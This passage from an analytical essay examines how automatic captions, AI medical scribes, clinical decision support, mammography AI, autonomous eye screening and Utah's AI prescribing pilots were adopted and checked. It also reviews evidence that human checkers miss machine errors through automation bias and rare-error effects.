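Money was one reason for the change. In its 2018 proposal *IP CTS Modernization and Reform*, the FCC wanted to control the programme's "exponential growth" and asked for comments on how much to pay for captions made by speech recognition alone. Its Disability Advisory Committee had already pointed to a need for additional minimum quality standards as the number of users grew, in *Methods for Assessing the Quality of IP Captioned Telephone Service (IPCTS)* (2017).

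In April 2021 the FCC allowed ClearCaptions to charge the fund for fully automatic captions. *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (FCC, 2021) made this approval conditional on verifying how the service performed for registered users. Four months later the FCC conditionally approved another company, CaptionCall, which planned to use automatic captions when no human assistant was free (FCC notice, 2021). Callers would otherwise have had to wait or go without captions. ClearCaptions received full certification in April 2023 (FCC, 2023).

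Yet no numerical reliability threshold seems to have decided the matter. As late as June 2024, nobody was measuring captioned calls against standards for accuracy, delay or how well they helped people communicate, according to MITRE's *Caption Quality Measures and Metrics Working Group Final Report* (2024). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had set up a group of users, providers and academics the year before to work out what such measures should be. Captions made with human assistants were not measured against such standards either, so the FCC had no established human error rate for a machine to match.

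Later in 2024, the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) set separate payment formulas for automatic and human-assisted captions, to give providers suitable incentives to offer both. The advocacy group TDI had asked for more. In *NexTalk*, a filing on another company's application, TDI urged the FCC to develop measures of quality and to keep services with human involvement viable until the agency had adopted those measures.

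Captions are used unchecked partly because they have to appear within seconds, which leaves no time for a separate review. The reader can also ask the other person on the call to repeat something that makes no sense. But a plausible error may give the reader no reason to ask, as when a pharmacist says "fifteen" and the caption reads "fifty". Most telephone calls aren't precision-critical work, but some are, and the service doesn't distinguish between them.

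### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation between a doctor and a patient, and a language model turns the conversation into a draft note. The doctor then edits and signs it. In principle, the doctor checks the whole note, and having been in the room makes this easier.

The time savings are modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial by Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to no scribe. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those with DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily have been chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per visit with a scribe may have been larger.

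A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a clearer effect. In three waves, in random order, 66 doctors and other practitioners received a scribe called Abridge. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that it saved them about 20 minutes a day on notes, after a few extreme values were excluded. The participants had volunteered and used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, which may explain why they gained more than the UCLA doctors.

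AusDoc's *AI scribes cut time spent note-taking by 10%, JAMA study suggests* describes a larger, non-randomised study that found a similar figure by comparing 1,809 US doctors who adopted scribes with 6,772 who didn't. The adopters spent 16 minutes less on notes per eight hours of scheduled clinic time and, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, saw half a patient more per week. All of these results are far below the 69% saving that *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found in simulated consultations, so a forecast based on the simulation would have been several times too high.

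Doctors seem to value the scribes for more than the time they save. In both trials they reported less exhaustion, but they knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm for a new tool could account for some of the improvement. Reviewing a draft may also be less tiring than writing a note from memory, even when it takes nearly as long.

The drafts can contain fluent sentences that nobody said, an error that older dictation software rarely made. When a recogniser gets a single word wrong, it usually substitutes one that sounds similar, such as "cereal" for "serial", and a reader can often guess what happened. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in *Careless Whisper* that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. Nearly 40% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they described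 violence the speaker hadn't mentioned.

AI scribes can invent text too, and since they summarise a conversation instead of transcribing it, they can also leave out something important. Taylor, Jost and colleagues, in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis in mid-2024. The 31 doctors who took part assessed 356 of their own draft notes:

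- 18% left out something the doctor would have included.
- 11.5% contained invented information.
- 9.3% included something from the visit that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person.
- 5.3% contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

One draft wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot had a potentially serious error in their first draft. Current scribes may well do better, but the Davis doctors could also have overlooked some errors, particularly omissions, because a draft shows no sign of what it left out.

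Individual doctors changed, on average, between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words in their drafts. Among 960 notes with detailed records, the median share of words changed was 9%, and doctors left 15% of the notes unchanged. Some of those drafts were presumably fine, and a doctor may have read them closely and found nothing to change. The pilot assessed drafts, not signed notes, so it gives no residual error rate to compare with the figures from Zhou and colleagues.

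In a 2026 Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, according to UW Medicine. Raters who didn't know who had written each note gave the AI lower scores in every case. The widest gap was on a visit for back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, as The Hospitalist reports. Two of the visits had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The parity tests had left out these conditions. The AI notes were unedited, so the study measures how much work is left for the doctor, not the quality of the final record.

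Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, said the time needed to review notes had replaced the time saved. An AI scribe can also take more of a doctor's time than a human scribe. In one emergency department, doctors spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that includes this study, reports that the AI scribe's notes were similar in quality to the human scribe's for adults but worse for children.

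As with front-end dictation, the employer can gain even where the doctor loses time. After its trial, Wisconsin extended the AI scribe to 556 practitioners. The number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of those scribes fell by $4.4 million. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the supplier can change the software at any time without notice, so a health system can't assume the scribe works the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Wisconsin responded by tracking measures such as documentation time every two weeks and investigating any sudden change. This may reveal a problem with the scribe, but it won't detect individual errors such as a wrong dose in a note.

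Hospitals have bought AI scribes quickly. In June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using records software from Epic, the largest supplier, belonged to a health system that had installed or was installing a scribe, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Adoption was more common at hospitals with heavier staff workloads and at those with more money.

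Fewer doctors use them. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28% of doctors said they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 29% used voice-based documentation tools in January 2026, up from 20% nine months earlier. Even doctors who have a scribe don't use it for every patient. At another emergency department in the review, doctors used a scribe for 11% of eligible visits, mostly for less urgent cases and patients who didn't need an interpreter. The software had no confidence score to identify the easier visits, so the doctors chose them themselves.

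## Clinical decision support: from alerts to systems that act alone

Clinical decision support advises doctors on the decisions that an AI scribe records, so a wrong answer can injure someone even if the record is accurate. One of the earliest programs matched specialists in a blinded test but never went into routine use, even though accuracy ought to matter more here than in any of the other histories.

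### MYCIN

Doctors using MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on antibiotics, answered questions about the patient, and the program applied several hundred rules based on specialists' judgement. Treatment for an infection such as meningitis often has to start before the laboratory has identified the microbe, so the doctor must work out which microbes are likely and choose drugs that act against them.

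*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's rules picked the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received to this set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one set came from a computer.

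| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better (of 80) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable microbe (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the test shows that it was about as good as the specialists, not better. The 65% measures the raters' approval rather than accuracy, because the raters disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The patients' own doctors never missed a treatable microbe, but in six of the ten cases they used more drugs than necessary.

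In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's builders explain why they never put it into a hospital. Most doctors seemed satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The builders also had trouble funding further work on the rules, two of their medical experts were leaving, and they wanted to move on to a better design. Within five years after they stopped, new antibiotics had made much of the program's knowledge out of date.

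The doctor's time at the terminal counts toward *m*, the cost of running the machine in the earlier arithmetic, and it made *m* many times larger than the effort of choosing an antibiotic unaided. An hour can still be worth spending if it prevents a death, but only a doctor who expected to make a mistake would have thought the hour worthwhile. Less experienced doctors, such as the resident, had the most to gain.

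A later account, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, attributes the outcome to legal concerns as well as the time it took to enter data. Yu and colleagues did list the legal implications among their unanswered questions. But the legal explanation is weaker, because the builders gave up for practical reasons before any hospital had to decide who would be responsible for a bad prescription.

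The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, supports the practical explanation. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and doctors in Stanford's oncology clinic began using it in May 1981. They spent five to seven minutes entering the patient's results on a screen that looked like the paper form it replaced, then accepted or changed the treatment ONCOCIN recommended. ONCOCIN also had an easier task, because the trials' written protocols already set out most of the rules.

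### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software avoids MYCIN's main problem because a doctor who orders drugs on a computer has already entered most of what the program needs to warn about allergies, doses or drug interactions. From 2011, the US federal government also encouraged such warnings by paying hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, on conditions that included turning on checks for drug interactions and allergies.

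Clinicians override most drug safety alerts. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates between 49% and 96%. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, across 23 studies. For drug interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports an average override rate of 90%, while O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put it at 79.8%.

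An override isn't necessarily a mistake. As with the blood test for prostate cancer, most warnings are false when the danger is rare. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 prescriptions would cause serious harm. The software flags 90% of the dangerous prescriptions (its sensitivity, *s*) and clears 90% of the safe ones (its specificity, *c*). If *b* is the share of prescriptions that are dangerous, the share of alerts that are true is

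$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

This quantity is the *positive predictive value*. Here the software raises 18 true alerts and 998 false ones, so about one alert in 56 is true.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 18 | 998 | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 20 | 998 | 2.0% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Danger ten times as common | 180 | 980 | 16% |

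Catching every dangerous prescription would barely change the share of alerts that are false, because false alerts come from safe prescriptions, which far outnumber dangerous ones. A doctor who dismisses every alert in the first row is right 98% of the time. But a doctor who dismisses 90% of them without telling true from false acts on only about two of the 18 true alerts. The software flags 90% of the dangerous prescriptions, but the doctor acts on only 9% of them.

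Estimates from real prescriptions are even less favourable. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) studied about 279,000 prescriptions that had triggered alerts in Massachusetts, and asked an expert panel how much harm the common alerts were likely to prevent. The panel estimated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one injury from a drug. By its estimates, about 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented injuries and 78% of the healthcare savings.

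The savings were about $1,000 per prevented injury, or $3 per alert. If the 10% is a share of the alerts that doctors saw, savings averaged about $24 per alert in that group and 74 cents per alert in the rest. At $120 an hour, 22 seconds of a doctor's time costs 74 cents. These savings count only medical bills, not the injury itself, and the panel's estimates were very uncertain. The figures still support Weingart and colleagues' advice to suppress low-value alerts.

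Doctors also dismiss useful alerts. Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. In one study of outpatients, reviewers agreed with 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of those for drug interactions and for kidney problems. Doctors may have learned from false alarms to click past the true ones. The harm is hard to estimate because only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed examined patient outcomes.

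*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* reports that doctors' override rates stayed high even where hospitals had already removed many alerts. A hospital that removes a warning may also worry about being blamed if a patient is later harmed, while no budget includes the seconds doctors lose to useless warnings.

### A sepsis model that spread before anyone outside tested it

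Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic, an electronic health records supplier, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5. University of Michigan researchers then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It flagged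 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis.

Even that overstates the benefit, because doctors had often recognised the sepsis themselves. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between the two AUCs to differing definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients in whom doctors already suspect sepsis. The original model even used antibiotic orders as an input. The Michigan team excluded scores generated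 after a clinician had intervened.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore had to test the model on its own patients to learn how well it worked there. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), only 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data.

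Convenience is the most likely reason for the early spread. The model ran inside software that the hospitals already owned and used data that staff already entered, so it required none of the effort that led to MYCIN's failure. US health agencies also judge hospitals on how they handle sepsis, so managers had a reason to show that they were acting on it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems.

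| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic's figure for the second version was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the claim held up. The second version is better, but at least three in four flagged patients still don't have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital can't copy another's threshold. NIST told users of form-reading machines to calibrate on their own forms for the same reason.

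The second version can't score a patient reliably in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during that period. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

Some evidence suggests that a sepsis alert can help if clinicians respond to it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of another system, TREWS, at five hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. But the fast responses were not assigned at random, and clinicians may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat.

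### Mammography: paid for first, useful later

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Its use spread rapidly after Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for it in 2002, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered.

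By then there was evidence against CAD. A 2007 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 centres, seven of which had adopted it. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means three more false alarms for every 100 women without cancer. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, so radiologists recalled about 31 women for each cancer, up from 24. Contemporary OB/GYN adds that biopsies rose by 19.7% and the rate of cancer detection didn't change.

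Lehman and colleagues found that CAD did not improve radiologists' reading of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. This addresses the objection that earlier studies tested early versions of CAD, mostly on scanned film, while radiologists were still learning to use them. The study covered more than 625,000 examinations by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and their specificity was almost identical.

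Women weren't assigned to CAD at random, so those screened with it may have differed from those screened without it. But the researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, and found that they missed more cancers with it. Some may have become less careful when the software marked nothing. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for it.

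CAD looked better when it replaced a second reader. In Britain two people read each screening mammogram, which catches more cancers than one reader but costs more. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested whether one reader with CAD could match two without it. Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both ways. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The American studies had compared one reader using CAD with one reader alone, so the software could add cost but couldn't reduce the amount of reading.

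Sweden also uses two readers, and researchers there tested newer AI in a trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a radiologist still read every examination, but the AI gave each one a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 got a second reader. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the examinations with higher scores.

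*Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial* (Veronica Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's results on detection and workload. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading* (Jessie Gommers and colleagues, 2026) adds the results on interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

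| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers is a more important test, because detecting a cancer doesn't help a woman if it would never have harmed her. That rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows what the researchers set out to test, that AI was not much worse than double reading on this measure, but it doesn't establish whether AI was better.

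Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers might have turned up at the next screening round, in which case AI found them earlier. Some may have been harmless. Later rounds should show how many were of each kind. The trial also used one AI product in one part of Sweden, with radiologists used to double reading.

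MASAI's result doesn't transfer directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. With no second reading to remove, a US clinic that buys the same software may detect more cancers but doesn't get the labour saving. The clinic needs somebody to pay for the software, as it did for CAD.

### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a doctor

People with diabetes need regular eye examinations because the disease can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but many in the United States don't get them. IDx-DR, the screening system that the FDA authorised in 2018 for use without a doctor's interpretation, is meant for clinics that have no eye specialist. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and within minutes the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

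*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR that recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of retinal photography operated the camera after a few hours' training, and a specialist reading centre supplied the correct diagnoses from more detailed images. Before the trial, the software's maker had agreed targets with the FDA of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for more than mild disease. The software achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and could give a result for 96% of patients.

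Both figures beat their targets, though the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%. A specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, but nobody reviews the patients it clears. Of the 581 people it cleared in the trial, 25 had the disease, or about one in 23. Because the disease usually progresses slowly, most such patients get another chance to be diagnosed a year later, so *L*, the loss from an undetected error, is lower than for a missed case of sepsis.

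For many of these patients, the right comparison for an AI examination is no examination at all. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth* (2024), Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination during their clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. At those rates, an AI with 87% sensitivity would detect 87% of cases, while a specialist who never missed a case would detect only 22%, because the other patients would not be examined.

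The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance for them. The American Medical Association's policy holds that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis. The developer's acceptance of liability removes an obvious objection for family doctors, who can't read retinal images and would otherwise be answerable for results they couldn't check. The clinic is still responsible if its staff fail to tell a patient about a referral.

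Payment came later, when a standard billing code for automated retinal diagnosis took effect in January 2021, allowing American doctors to bill insurers for it. Medicare set a national rate of roughly $45 the following year. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2023) found 15,097 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease by mid-2023 in a very large database of US insurance claims. The claims came mainly from richer, urban areas with academic hospitals, where specialists were already easier to find. The count includes competing products and misses unbilled tests, but it is small compared with the roughly 38 million Americans who have diabetes.

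A small clinic may have too few patients to cover the system's cost. Suppose the camera, software and staff time cost $15,000 a year. At $45 a test, the clinic needs 334 tests a year to break even, or more than six a week. Staff also have to fit a new task, photographing eyes, into the visit. With CAD, in contrast, the clinic was paid extra for a mammogram it was going to take anyway.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

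Utah has let AI go beyond diagnosis to treatment. In its first pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs that patients already take for chronic conditions. Politico reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI acted alone, and that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance covering the AI. Doctronic had told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure measures agreement with doctors on a different task, so it is weak evidence of how often the AI would renew a drug that a patient should stop taking.

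A second pilot began on October 5, 2026, this time for new prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments without a visit to a doctor, but only from a short list of products that patients put on their skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), sets out how the checks loosen:

| Patients | Check by a physician |
|---|---|
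| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

This schedule moves from full checking to nearly unchecked use within 500 patients. By the calculation used earlier for error-free cheques, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would show only that the rate of such errors is probably below 3%. If all 500 were free of serious errors, that limit would fall to 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, since a bad choice usually means irritated skin, but not for a blood thinner, because the rate of serious errors could still be as high as six in every thousand patients.

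The weekly sample can reveal a large change, such as a faulty software update, but it can't protect the patients outside it and is slow to detect smaller problems. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, the physician would have an 18% chance of finding any error in a given week. Two months of prescribing also can't show how the AI handles rare cases, so the pilot has so far mainly provided evidence of what a regulator will permit. Utah accepted a small number of supervised cases as proof because it had first restricted the AI to a narrow task with mild consequences.

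### Which factor explains each outcome

The four possible explanations overlap, and no two of these systems differ in just one of them, but the evidence still supports some judgements much better than others.

| System | Outcome | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Never in routine use | Workflow |
| Prescribing alerts | Widely installed, mostly overridden | Workflow and payment for the installation, too many false alarms for the overrides |
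| Epic's first sepsis model | Hundreds of hospitals despite weak performance | Workflow |
| CAD for mammography | Most Medicare screening by 2008, with no gain in accuracy | Payment |
| AI in the MASAI trial | 44% fewer readings | Accuracy, in a system that already paid for two readers |
| IDx-DR | Allowed to act alone, but little used | Accuracy for the permission, workflow and payment for the low use |
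| Utah's acne pilot | Allowed to act almost alone after 500 patients | Low stakes |

Accuracy had little influence on whether hospitals installed software that only advised doctors. Convenience and payment mattered more. Weak advice looked harmless because the doctor remained responsible for the decision, and nobody measured the staff time lost to false alarms. But no doctor would catch IDx-DR's errors on the patients it cleared, so the FDA wanted evidence of accuracy from a trial with targets fixed in advance.

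Liability is the hardest of the four to assess. The makers of IDx-DR and Doctronic both took out insurance when they removed the clinician's check, which suggests that customers or regulators would otherwise have balked. But this didn't bring IDx-DR many users. Accepting liability may be necessary for unchecked use in medicine without increasing demand for it.

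## Why human checkers miss errors

Hospitals installed weak advisory software partly because a doctor was there to catch its mistakes. The error rate after checking is *p*(1 − *d*), where *p* is the machine's error rate and *d* is the share of its errors that the checker catches.

Suppose a machine gets 10% of items wrong and its checkers catch 90% of the errors. The supplier then cuts the machine's error rate to 1%.

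| Machine's error rate | Share of errors caught | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% |

Suppose checkers catch 90% of a machine's errors, and a new machine makes a tenth as many. If the checkers stay as careful as before, the number of errors left after checking also falls tenfold. If they come to trust the machine and catch only half of its errors, the number left falls by half. If they stop checking, as many errors remain as with the old machine.

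### Trust in the machine

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how readily radiologists accept wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

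| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly *d*. Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Its members averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA (2023), the radiology society that published the study.

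The two columns compare right AI suggestions with wrong ones and include no readings without AI, so some of the gap comes from right suggestions helping the radiologists. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan clear in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers called it clear in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience protected readers much better here than in mammography, though 30 readings per group is a small sample.

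People also overlook what the machine overlooks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI.

Seeing any answer first may be enough to weaken a person's check, even without special faith in machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses about equally.

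### Rare errors

People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Haste explains part of this laboratory effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that it largely disappeared when volunteers could go back and correct their last answer. But something similar happens to professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw had cancer,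 and missed 12% of the cancers.

A better machine makes errors rarer, which alone should lower *d*. The volunteers' figures suggest that this drop needn't cancel the machine's improvement. If the error rate fell 50-fold, from 50% to 1%, and the share of errors missed rose from 7% to 30%, the residual error would still fall about twelvefold, from 3.5% to 0.3%. These figures don't cover error rates as low as one in a thousand, which precision-critical work often requires.

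Experiments with unusually many errors may therefore make checkers look better than they are. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave their readers one case of cancer for every healthy woman, a far higher proportion than any screening clinic sees.

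### Errors that read well

A language model's errors can read as smoothly as its correct statements. This plausibly makes people check less carefully, but Sánchez found no study that tested the idea directly. A direct test would have to show checkers the same errors in both fluent and clumsy wording.

There is some evidence that doctors follow wrong advice from language models. In one randomised trial in the review, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a model. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's suggestions on three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the other group. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which didn't prevent the problem. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced it.

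Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the result differs from mammography because a written diagnosis takes more work to check. A radiologist can look at a spot the software has marked, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a check helps little when it takes nearly as much work as the task itself, but the trial didn't test this explanation.

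### Loss of skill

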